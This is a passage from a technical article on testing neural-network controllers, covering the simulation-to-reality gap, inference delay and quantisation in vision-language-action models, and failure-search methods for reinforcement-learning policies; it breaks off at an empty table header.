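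| Average error in depth measurements | 0.11 m | 0.11 m | 0.04 m |

The path differences of over 3 m are very large for tracks that measure 4 m by 4 m in the first room and 6 m by 5 m in the new one. They partly measure the same thing as the failure counts, because a car that leaves the road early drives a much shorter path than one that finishes the lap.

The simulated car turned left much too sharply but was only 0.16 m off on right turns, probably because the simulator had been tuned on right turns. In a three-second test of forward motion, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the physical car, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that its average speed was 70% lower.

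ViL removed almost all of the actuation gap, as expected, since the car in a ViL test is real. Braking was an exception. The braking distance was 18 cm in the physical drives, but 5 cm longer in ViL and 2 cm shorter in SIL.

The comparison of failures is more informative because it separates the effects of motion and perception. SIL and ViL gave the network similar simulated images but moved the car differently, and the network failed every hard run in both, so realistic motion did not help it. Realistic images did help, since failures fell from five in ViL to none in mixed reality, which also used the real car but supplied different images. On an image similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93.

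For the modular system, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The system then completed all eight hard runs on the physical car and all eight in SIL, and the difference between the paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. Perception errors had therefore caused the four physical failures, which did not appear in SIL because its sensor data were cleaner.

This is good evidence that perception mattered more than actuation for this car. Actuation could matter more for a heavy vehicle at high speed, where tyre grip and suspension have a larger effect. The simulator's graphics were not photorealistic, which may have made the perception gap larger than it would be in a commercial simulator. The controllers ran on a workstation, so the comparison leaves out the effects of on-board computing.

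Mixed reality has limits too. It is bound to resemble the physical drives closely, because most of each image comes from the real camera. The pasted obstacles are the part most likely to be wrong, and their alignment was worst away from the centre of the picture. The overlap between the outline of a pasted obstacle and that of a real one in the same place was 81% for a single obstacle 40 cm away, but only 29% for two obstacles side by side at 160 cm.

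Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using ViL and mixed reality to replay failures found in SIL. This would have exposed the false alarm in the hard scenario but missed the modular system's real failures, because SIL produced no failures to replay. To find false confidence, a tester also has to replay some of the tests that passed in SIL.

Few other studies trace how a gap in sensing or motion affects the test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. About three-quarters try to reduce it, mainly by making traffic scenarios or sensor data more realistic. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 studies measure more than one of sensor data, vehicle motion, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. According to the survey, a smaller difference in one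 of these doesn't establish that simulated and physical tests will give the same result. For example, making an image more realistic may not change how the network drives.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

A simulator with a reality gap can still help to estimate how often a controller succeeds on hardware. The correction that combines a fast simulator with a detailed one also works here, if the tester pairs a few simulated runs with physical trials of the same configurations:

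estimated real success rate = success rate of all simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

As an invented example, suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. The tester then tries 50 other configurations both in simulation and on the physical robot, with these results:

| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
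|---|---|---|
| Success on the robot | 34 | 1 |
| Failure on the robot | 6 | 9 |

The robot succeeds in 35 of the 50 physical trials and 40 of the 50 matching simulated ones. The average difference is −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

The 50 physical trials alone would also give 70%, but with a larger standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. The corrected estimate's error depends mainly on how much the differences vary. They are zero in 43 of the pairs and plus or minus 1 in the other seven, so their average has a standard error of √((7/50 − 0.1²) / 50), or 5.1 points. The limited number of simulated runs raises this only slightly, to 5.3. Without the simulator, the tester would need about 76 physical trials to get the same precision, so the simulated runs save about 26 physical trials.

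The benefit depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree about individual configurations. If 11 pairs disagreed and the average difference were still −10 points, the standard error would be 6.6 points, and the simulated runs would no longer help. To avoid making the estimate worse, the tester can give the simulator a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = real success rate in the pairs + w × (success rate of all simulated runs − simulated success rate in the pairs)

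A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulator out. The best weight rises as the paired results match more closely.

As a rough guide, pass/fail results in *Mind the Gap!* differed for about 43 of the 285 combinations (15%), close to the 14% in the invented example. With that much disagreement and many simulated runs, each pair would have been worth about 1.3 ordinary physical trials. This saving is modest and applies to one small car on one track.

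The correction works only if the pairs are a random sample of the configurations that the simulated runs cover. If a search selected the pairs because they looked dangerous, the average difference would be wrong. The controller must also be the same in both settings, which rules out separate networks for simulation and reality.

Car manufacturers will need to run physical tests in any case under the UN rules approved in June 2026. If they chose those tests at random, they could reproduce them in the simulator to obtain pairs of physical and simulated results.

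Paired trials are much less useful for showing that failures are rare. If 50 pairs contain no disagreement, the formula's correction and the calculated standard error of the differences are both zero. Yet the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence, and all the disagreements could be failures that the simulator misses. Additional simulated runs don't reduce that 6% limit. To show that the simulator misses fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs, the tester would need about 3,000 pairs without a disagreement, which takes as many physical runs as testing without a simulator.

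## What large networks do to test time and test results

A given safety claim needs the same number of runs whatever the controller's size. A black-box test uses only the controller's inputs and outputs, so a tester can test a network with 5,000 parameters and one with 7 billion in the same configurations and judge both with the same oracle. Proofs, by contrast, get harder as networks grow.

Network size still affects black-box tests because a larger network usually takes longer to compute each decision. This lengthens every simulated run and delays commands on a real vehicle. Developers also compress large networks to fit on the computer in a vehicle or robot, so the network they deploy may differ from the one they tested.

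### The time spent on inference

Each time the controller runs its network to choose what to do next, it performs one inference. If the simulator waits for the result:

inference time per run = episode length × decisions per second × time per inference

A 30-second episode with 10 decisions a second needs 300 inferences, which take 6 seconds at 20 ms each and 150 seconds at 500 ms each. For 3,000 runs on one machine, inference takes 5 hours at 20 ms and just over 5 days at 500 ms, not counting the simulator's own computation.

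Networks for continuous control, where the commands are quantities such as motor speeds, have traditionally been small. *RLtools* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2024) lists ten influential works on reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2021, all of which used networks with two or three hidden layers. With 20 inputs, the largest would have about 537,000 parameters. The paper also reports that a policy with about 5,300 parameters took 0.3 ms per inference on the processor of a 27-gram drone.

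The vision-language-action models (VLAs) of 2025 and 2026 are far larger. A VLA receives camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a bowl on a plate, and returns robot movements. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) and *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) give times for several VLAs, measured during studies of compression. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) gives times for driving systems that include a vision-language model.

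| Controller | Computer | One inference | 300 inferences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy, 5,300 parameters | Drone's processor | 0.3 ms | 0.09 s | Eschmann and colleagues |
| π0.5, a VLA with 3.4 billion | H100 data-centre GPU | 32 ms | 10 s | Bukhari and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with over 7 billion | RTX 4090 desktop GPU | 140 ms | 42 s | Xu and colleagues |
| SimLingo, a driving system | RTX 5090 desktop GPU | 539 ms on average | 162 s | *ROSE-Drive* |

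Many VLAs return several commands per inference, so 300 commands take fewer than 300 inferences. OpenVLA-OFT returns eight, which averages about 17 ms per command. π0.5 needed about 65,000 inferences for 2,000 simulated episodes, or 33 per episode. At the 81 ms per inference that Bukhari and colleagues measured with their own software, that is about an hour and a half of inference. Thousands of runs are therefore practical even for a network of this size.

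This saves time, but the robot doesn't use new images until it has carried out the whole series of commands. When Xu and colleagues had two related VLAs carry out 50 commands before using new images, instead of the intended 10, the success rate fell. Changing this number to save time therefore changes the controller being tested.

Memory limits how many runs fit on one machine. At two bytes per parameter, 7 billion parameters occupy 14 GB, and Xu and colleagues measured a peak of about 16 GB for OpenVLA-OFT. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so it can hold one copy and a renderer but not two copies. A tester can still run several scenes in parallel by passing their images through one copy as a batch, although each extra scene adds computation and memory.

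The renderer and the network may also compete for the same GPU. If the simulator waits for each command, the two run in turn, and the only effect is a longer test. In a real-time test, rendering can slow the network and add a delay that wouldn't exist in a car, where a real camera supplies the images. A second GPU avoids this but makes each test station more expensive. For their precise comparisons, Bukhari and colleagues timed each network alone on an idle GPU, because times measured during simulated episodes varied by up to 24% between days and GPUs. *ROSE-Drive* likewise reports times measured outside the simulator.

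### Delay that a waiting simulator hides

At 20 m/s, a car travels 3 m during a 150 ms delay and 10 m during a 500 ms delay. A simulator that waits for each command leaves out this distance, and so do offline tests, as Li (2026) points out in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*.

Bench2Drive, the set of 220 short routes in CARLA, normally pauses the simulation while the controller computes. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists published Bench2Drive scores for several planners. UniDrive-WM scored 79.3 out of 100 and took 2.5 seconds per decision, while the paper's own planner, also called SWIFT, scored 80.3 and took 0.11 seconds. Their scores are almost equal, although at 20 m/s a car using UniDrive-WM would travel 50 m before a command took effect.

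Wang and colleagues then added delays to SWIFT's commands. Until each command arrived, the simulated car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings. They drove the 220 routes three times at each delay.

| Added delay | Driving score | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

The 100 ms delay is close to SWIFT's real inference time, so SWIFT's usual score is probably about 5 points too high for a car that keeps moving while the network computes. The drop in successful runs at 100 ms is small enough to be chance, but all three driving scores at that delay were lower than any of the three without delay.

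The experiment combines the effect of delay with the effect of making fewer decisions. The planner made its next decision only after the previous command had taken effect, so with a one-second delay it made one decision a second instead of ten. Keeping the decision rate constant would show how much damage the delay does by itself. Wang and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because SWIFT's main selling point is speed. SWIFT runs a large network in the background about once a second and a smaller one for every decision.

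Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, found a weaker effect with a different planner, UniAD. When they varied how often it could issue a new command on the same routes, its driving score rose from 32.9 at one command a second to 39.5 at 20 commands a second, then levelled off. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* puts the variation between runs on this benchmark at about 5 points, so a 7-point difference between two rates is not strong evidence by itself, but the scores at 14 different rates show a general upward trend. UniAD's score may also have had less room to fall than SWIFT's, since UniAD drove badly even at the full command rate.

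The researchers then measured how long each of the planners' inferences took and made the simulated car hold its old command for roughly that time. UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions a second and scored 30.7, lower than at any of the fixed rates, including one a second. VAD, a faster planner, scored 31.9, against 42.4 in the standard test. TCP, a much lighter network, kept up with the simulator and scored about the same as before.

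Some of UniAD's decisions took much longer than its average. When one of its modules predicted a possible collision, the planner started an extra calculation that took more than 150 ms, so the car was slowest to respond when something was in front of it. Ji and colleagues removed that module, and the score rose by 17%. In a simulator that waits for each decision, the delay would not have affected the score.

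General-purpose models still have large delays when they drive a real car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four such models, none of them a VLA, drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in a car park. The car kept following the last command while the model computed the next one. In one development trial, the car travelled 2.4 m in that time, although the speed limit in the final version was only 3.5 m/s.

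OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the four models to finish. It took 4 minutes and 44 seconds on its second attempt, averaging less than half a metre per second. Eight of the 11 attempts failed at the first turn. Ramabadran and colleagues found that the models acted on old images but also misjudged which side of the cones the lane was on, so delay can't explain all the failures.

### When the tested network is not the deployed one

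Quantisation, the most common way to compress a large network, stores each parameter, or weight, with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so if a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the available values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Some methods also round the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Pruning removes parts of the network, and converting a network for another chip can change the order of its calculations and therefore their rounding.

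Engineers often check a converted controller by comparing its outputs with the original's. MathWorks' *Run SIL and PIL Verification for Reinforcement Learning* simulates a pendulum with the original controller, with code generated from it on a desktop computer, and with the same code on a Raspberry Pi, then checks that the commands match within a tolerance. This comparison is good at catching faulty conversions, but the size of the difference doesn't reliably predict how the controller will behave.

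Bukhari and colleagues ran more than 180,000 simulated episodes with four VLAs before and after quantisation. Two quantisation methods changed π0.5's commands by almost the same amount, 3.3% and 3.6% on average. But under altered conditions, the first method reduced the success rate by 2.3 percentage points and the second by only 0.1.

The altered conditions came from LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, instruction wording and other details of the simulated robot-arm tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The compression methods included simple rounding and two methods designed for VLAs. The method from *ActQuant* (2026) gives more bits to the parts of the network that most affect the robot's actions, while QuantVLA rounds activations as well as weights. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

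| Network | Compression | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4 bits, simple rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | 3 bits, simple rounding | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | 3 bits, ActQuant | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 4 bits, simple rounding | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 4 bits, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4 bits, ActQuant | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3 bits, ActQuant | −1.7 | −8.4 |

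On the standard tasks, most of these losses are too small to detect without thousands of episodes. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that a test of 200 episodes can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points, while one of 2,000 can detect a difference of 1.6. QuantVLA reported a gain of 1.5 points for GR00T from 200 episodes, but the larger test showed a loss of 0.2. The losses are easier to detect on the altered tasks, probably because a small error can change the network's decision when it was already close.

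Simple rounding to four bits did well here, but compression can also fail. Xu and colleagues ran 94,574 simulated episodes with four VLAs. When they rounded all of OpenVLA-OFT's weights and activations to eight bits, its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.5% to 2.5%. The main cause was rounding the last layer, which produces the robot's movements and has only 28,672 of the network's 7.4 billion parameters. Leaving that layer at full precision restored the success rate to 97.5%. Bukhari and colleagues did not compress this layer in OpenVLA-OFT, which may explain why they saw no similar drop.

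Developers need to test the exact combination of layers, bits and adjustments that will run on the robot, because testing one part at a time doesn't show how the whole network will behave. Xu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of 126 layers to four bits in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, and got a success rate of 7.0%. Rounding 41 more layers raised it to 70.5%, perhaps because some of the errors cancelled out. The effect disappeared when they first adjusted the rounding to data from two robot episodes.

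Pruning can change which failures occur without lowering the overall score. When Ji and colleagues removed UniAD's module for recognising the fixed parts of a scene, the driving score rose slightly, but the share of collisions involving fixed objects increased to 55%.

The same weights can behave differently in different software. Bukhari and colleagues ran an uncompressed π0.5 with two programs for executing networks, and its success rate on LIBERO-plus was 3.7 points lower with one of them. They traced part of the difference to how that program generated random numbers and prepared the images, but some remains unexplained. One compression method also produced a number too large for the 16-bit format, which crashed the program partway through a group of tasks, although the average error in the commands had not indicated a problem.

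There is less evidence from physical robots. *ActQuant* reports that π0.5 succeeded in 75.0% of trials on a real robot arm at three bits and 77.5% at 16 bits. The results for individual tasks suggest that each of the four tasks was tried 20 times, which would make the difference two trials out of 80. These figures, which come from the method's developers, would also be compatible with a loss of 10 percentage points.

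Xu and colleagues ran 50 physical trials for each combination of two VLAs, two tasks and six levels of precision. Rounding weights and activations to eight bits changed the success rate by no more than 6 points, even for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate had collapsed in simulation. Rounding π0.5's weights to four bits and its activations to eight had done no harm in simulation, but on the robot it was much worse than rounding the weights alone. Across both networks and tasks, also rounding the activations lowered the success rate by 18 to 40 points. The researchers had trained separate versions of the networks for the robot and used different tasks, so these results don't measure the reality gap. They do show that a compression setting that works in one version of a network may not work in another.

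Compression doesn't necessarily reduce the delay either. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, it cut OpenVLA-OFT's memory use from 15.0 to 6.1 GiB but increased the time per inference from 140 to 181 ms. Many chips must convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them, which can take more time than the smaller size saves. Bukhari and colleagues found that four-bit versions were up to 14% faster than the originals on one GPU, but up to 1.9 times slower on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots. LIBERO's simulator waits for each command, so the success rates above don't reflect any harm from the extra delay.

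### Tests that look inside the network

Some tests use the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with their tool DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run. If 700 of a network's 1,000 units have exceeded the threshold, coverage is 70%, and the tester looks for inputs that activate the other 300.

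Measuring coverage adds little computation, because the tester only records the units' outputs during inferences that the test needs anyway. Increasing coverage can take a lot of computation, because finer versions of the measure divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. With 1,000 sections per unit, a network with 100,000 units has 100 million sections to reach. The tester also needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier may not provide.

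High neuron coverage is weak evidence of a good test. Coverage is useful for ordinary code because a line that never runs can't reveal its faults, but an active unit in a network may contribute to both right and wrong answers. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase coverage and found that these revealed fewer faults and looked less natural. They checked outputs for individual inputs, so the results don't show whether coverage predicts failures in a closed loop.

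Xu and colleagues used a different internal measure, kurtosis, which describes how often a layer receives extreme values, which are hard to round accurately. In OpenVLA-OFT, the last layer and a group of earlier layers had nearly the same kurtosis (834 and 835). In closed-loop tests, compressing only the last layer reduced the success rate to 18.0%, while compressing only the earlier ones left it at 99.5%. The researchers suggest that an error in the last layer matters more because it goes straight into the robot's movements.

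Mutation testing evaluates the tests rather than the controller. The tester makes altered copies of the network, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The alteration might be corrupting some training data or removing a layer. If a mutant is clearly worse than the original but still passes, the tests are too weak. Some tools change the weights directly, which is quick, while others change the training process and retrain the network, which imitates developers' mistakes more closely. Training is partly random, so the tester may need to train each mutant several times to tell the effect of the change from chance.

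With 50 kinds of change and 20 copies of each, the tester has to train 1,000 networks. Eschmann and colleagues trained a small pendulum controller in 0.54 seconds on a laptop, so training 1,000 would take nine minutes. If each network took a day to train, 1,000 would take almost three years on one machine. If each mutant then drives 100 of the 30-second episodes described above, at 500 ms per inference, the inferences alone take 174 days on one machine.

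Compressed networks can serve as mutants for checking whether a test suite detects faults. QuantVLA's compressed version of GR00T passed almost as many LIBERO tasks as the original but failed noticeably more often in LIBERO-plus, so the standard tasks were too weak to detect the damage. This comparison required no retraining.

### How often vision-language-action models fail

A VLA's measured failure rate depends heavily on how the tester chose the scenes. Some researchers use fixed sets of tasks such as LIBERO, while others search for scenes in which the VLA fails. The search needs only the scene and the result, so it works the same way for large and small networks.

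Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested four VLAs on a simple simulated task, picking up one of seven objects. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Start with scenes that differ as much as possible from those already tested.
2. Once there are both successes and failures, train a surrogate to predict the probability of failure from the object, its position and its orientation.
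3. Generate new candidate scenes, some of them close to earlier failures.
4. Give each candidate a score of α × probability of failure + (1 − α) × difference from earlier scenes.
5. Run the candidate with the highest score, retrain the surrogate and repeat from step 3.

The weight α rises during the test to at most 0.85, so the search is broad at first and later concentrates on likely failures. Kanwal and colleagues measure how varied the failures are by counting the regions of the table in which failures occur. This measure of coverage doesn't require access to the network.

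GR00T N1.6 had a failure rate of 65.3% with FATE-VLA and 35.6% with a comparison method. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports a rate above both from tests designed to provoke failures in three VLAs. The table compares these rates with uncompressed networks' results on fixed tasks.

| How the scenes were chosen | Networks | Episodes | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO tasks | Four VLAs | 1,000–2,000 per network | 2.5–7.3% | Bukhari and colleagues |
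| LIBERO-plus, altered conditions | The same four | 2,016–5,014 per network | 13–48% | Bukhari and colleagues |
| Search with a surrogate | GR00T N1.6 | Not listed | 65% | Kanwal and colleagues |
| Tests designed to provoke failures | Three VLAs | 1,200 in total | 92% | *VLAMotor* |

None of these figures estimates how often a robot would fail in a home or factory. Computing time is not yet the main obstacle to showing that a VLA rarely fails. π0.5 could complete the 3,000 LIBERO episodes needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs with a little over two hours of inference. But at its 3.5% failure rate on the standard tasks, it would fail about 105 of them, too many to support that claim.

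## What changes when the controller was trained by reinforcement learning

Many of the networks described so far learned by imitation. Each training image came with a human driver's steering angle or a demonstrator's movement, and the network learned to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the total. Because nobody supplies the right action, it is harder for a tester to say what counts as a failure. But training also produces a record of hundreds or thousands of failures, which can help the tester find more.

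### Judging a policy without correct answers

Reinforcement learning usually treats the control loop as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tested a simulated car that has to park itself, and the task illustrates each part of the process:

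- The state describes the car and its surroundings at one moment, including the car's position and heading and which spaces are occupied.
- The action is a throttle setting and a steering angle.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Here the simulator plays this role.
- The reward is a number for each step. The car receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the target space, a bonus for reaching it, and a large penalty for hitting a parked car.
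- The policy maps what the car observes to an action.

Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

A test of this car is a whole episode, because the car can reach the parking space by several routes and an action is good or bad only in combination with the actions that follow it. A single image with a correct steering angle tests little, since a turn that suits one route may be wrong for another. For the parking task, a test's configuration consists of 24 numbers: the target space, the car's heading, two coordinates for its position, and whether each of the 20 spaces is occupied.

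The return is not a reliable test oracle for safety, because a low return doesn't necessarily mean a safety failure. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per metre at each step, the bonus is 5 and the penalty for a collision is 50. A car that starts far away and parks safely after 60 steps, at an average distance of 10 m, has a return of −55 (ignoring the discount). A car that hits its neighbour after five steps, at an average distance of 4 m, has a return of −52, so a tester who looked only for the lowest return would investigate the car that parked safely.

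In other tasks, the return does not show how close a successful policy came to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a policy that balances a pole on a cart and earns one point per step for up to 500 steps. Every successful episode scores 500, whether the pole stayed upright or nearly fell. The reward can also give too little weight to something that matters. Further training on the rig raised the reward of Picerno and colleagues' engine controller, but the controller still produced excess soot.

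Some failures are unavoidable under any policy. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so no policy can avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead if there is no room to steer around them. Biagiola and Tonella exclude such cases with rules for valid configurations. For example, no car may occupy the target space, and the policy's car may not start too close to a parked car to manoeuvre. Lin and colleagues call a test valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. For three of their four tasks, they provide separate policies to check that every failure they found was avoidable.

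### When the same start sometimes fails

A policy may choose its actions partly at random. During training, the network has to try unfamiliar actions to discover better ones, and some policies remain random afterwards. The plant can also add randomness. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives each starting configuration a probability of failure instead of a single pass or fail verdict. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the configurations that occur in normal use.

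If a policy fails a configuration 20% of the time, one run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The chance that n runs all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 runs and 4.4% for 14, so the tester needs 14 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

How to divide a fixed number of runs depends on what the tester wants to learn. With 1,400 runs, a tester could check 100 suspicious configurations 14 times each. A tester estimating the overall failure rate would do better to run 1,400 different configurations once each, because repeating one configuration adds little information about the others.

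Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. This makes a failure easy to reproduce and debug. But a configuration that fails with 20% of seeds will then either fail every time or, more likely, pass every time.

### Failure records from training

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed how many random tests it can take to find a failure in a good policy. They trained a simulated humanoid for fewer than 300,000 episodes to stand without falling, and the typical finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. Training a classifier to recognise dangerous starts would require many falls, and therefore many times more tests.

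Earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, so the researchers learned from those:

1. During training, record each episode's starting configuration, the stage of training, the amount of deliberate randomness in the policy, and whether it failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. Draw a batch of random configurations and run the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted probability.
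4. Repeat step 3 with a new batch until the policy fails.

The method was also applied to a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table shows the median over five policies for each task.

| To find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Tests chosen by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time with random tests | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
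| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The predictor cut the number of tests by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but the total time by factors of only 27 and 61. On a physical robot, where each test takes much longer, the number of tests would matter more.

A simpler method is to rerun the configurations that failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this found a failure after a median of about 10,000 tests. It found none for one of the five policies, which had learned to handle all its old failures but still fell from other starting configurations.

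The predictor can also help to estimate the failure rate, which most searches can't do. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, with a test probability proportional to:

probability in normal use × √(predicted probability of failure)

The square root allows for the randomness of individual runs. If one start fails 4% of the time and another 1%, and both are equally common in normal use, the method tests the first twice as often, not four times. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 15,000 tests instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. These savings make testing practical in simulation, but not necessarily on physical hardware. Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm station completed 850 episodes a day, and at that rate 15,000 tests would take almost 18 days.

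All of this assumes the finished policy fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If it has developed a new weakness, the predictor may rate the starts that trigger it as safe and rarely select them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests would expose a common new weakness but probably not a rare one.

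### Fuzzing and classifiers

A tester who has the finished policy but no training records can use fuzzing, which makes many small changes to earlier test inputs. MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, changes starting states. It selects which starts to change next based on the return, and uses a statistical model to detect new sequences of states. According to Lin and colleagues, a replication by Mazouni and colleagues found this model effective but slow. When Lin and colleagues used it on a humanoid with 47 starting values, analysing one test took about 553 seconds. Preparing the usual 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the model off.

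Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier on configurations from the training records, each labelled pass or fail, and gives extra weight to the failures because they are rare. A genetic algorithm or a hill-climbing search then looks for configurations with a high predicted probability of failure. Hill climbing repeatedly makes small changes to one configuration and keeps the best result. INDAGO can calculate which number in the configuration most affects the prediction and change that one.

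Both searches can start from configurations that failed during training. Suppose a partly trained policy failed to park beside an occupied space, but the finished policy succeeds. The situation may still be difficult for it, so starting the car facing the opposite way could be enough to make it fail.

INDAGO found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues across the parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO's search to also favour configurations that differ from one another.

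One weakness of the training records is that the policy was still exploring when they were made, so it may have crashed because of a random action rather than a difficult start. Biagiola and Tonella argue that the classifier only has to give the search useful guidance, since INDAGO runs the real policy before it reports a failure.

### Predicting a failure by imagining the episode

INDAGO's classifier uses only the configuration and the result, and ignores everything that happened in between. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use the whole episode. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who compressed robot networks.) Their surrogate, DreamTest, is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop step by step. It works as follows:

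1. Collect the observations, actions and rewards from every step of the training episodes, together with each configuration and result.
2. Train the world model to predict the next observation, reward and action, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and the probability that it has failed if it ends there.
3. Give the model a new configuration. It generates an internal starting state, predicts the policy's action, predicts the state that follows, and continues in this way until the imagined episode has probably ended or reaches a time limit.
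4. Imagine several episodes for the same configuration, with some randomness in each, and average their failure scores.
5. Use a search to find configurations with high scores, and run those in the simulator.

Step 3 uses neither the simulator nor the real policy, because the model has learned to imitate the policy as well.

The failure score has to allow for uncertainty about when the episode ends. If dₜ is the predicted probability of ending at step t and yₜ is the predicted probability of failure, the score for one imagined episode is:

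score = d₁y₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂y₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)d₃y₃ + …

Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the car stops at step 1, with a failure probability of 0.9. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of stopping at step 2, with a failure probability of 0.6. Otherwise it stops at step 3, with a failure probability of 0.1. The chances of ending at the three steps are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.09 + 0.27 + 0.045, or about 0.41. Taking the highest failure prediction would give 0.9, even though the episode probably doesn't end at step 1.

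Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on the parking task, on keeping a humanoid upright for 300 steps, and on driving a car around a simulated track using camera images. They gave each method 50 simulator runs and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of new failures, meaning failures in configurations not already listed as failing in the training records.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
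|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, average of ten models, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate, average of ten models | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, single model, best search | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, single model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Random testing or MDPFuzz | Under 1 | 4 at most | Under 1 |

With ten models, DreamTest's advantage was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. In another experiment, the researchers kept the trained world model but removed the imagined episodes and predicted failure directly from the configuration. Prediction quality fell by more than half for driving and by about a fifth for parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid. This suggests that imagined episodes help less with the humanoid because its starting posture largely determines whether it will fall, while a car's result depends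 more on what it does during the episode.

The random driving tests found surprisingly few failures. When the researchers reran roads from the training records, the finished policy failed on about 13% of them. At that rate, 50 random roads should produce about six failures, but the reported figure is below one. Perhaps the random tests used easier roads than the training did. If so, DreamTest's advantage over random testing depends partly on how the tester generates roads.

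The imagined episodes don't have to be accurate in detail, because the search depends only on the order of the failure scores. In the driving task, an imagined car sometimes keeps going past the point where the real one would have crashed, which lowers the scores but can leave their order intact. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on extra failures, so a score of 0.41 doesn't mean a 41% chance of failure.

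### Old labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues identified two faults in earlier evaluations of such surrogates. The first is that researchers measured a surrogate's accuracy using results recorded during training as the correct labels, although the policy continued to change after most of those episodes. Xu and colleagues instead reran the configurations with the finished policy.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Recorded failures that now passed | Recorded passes that now failed |
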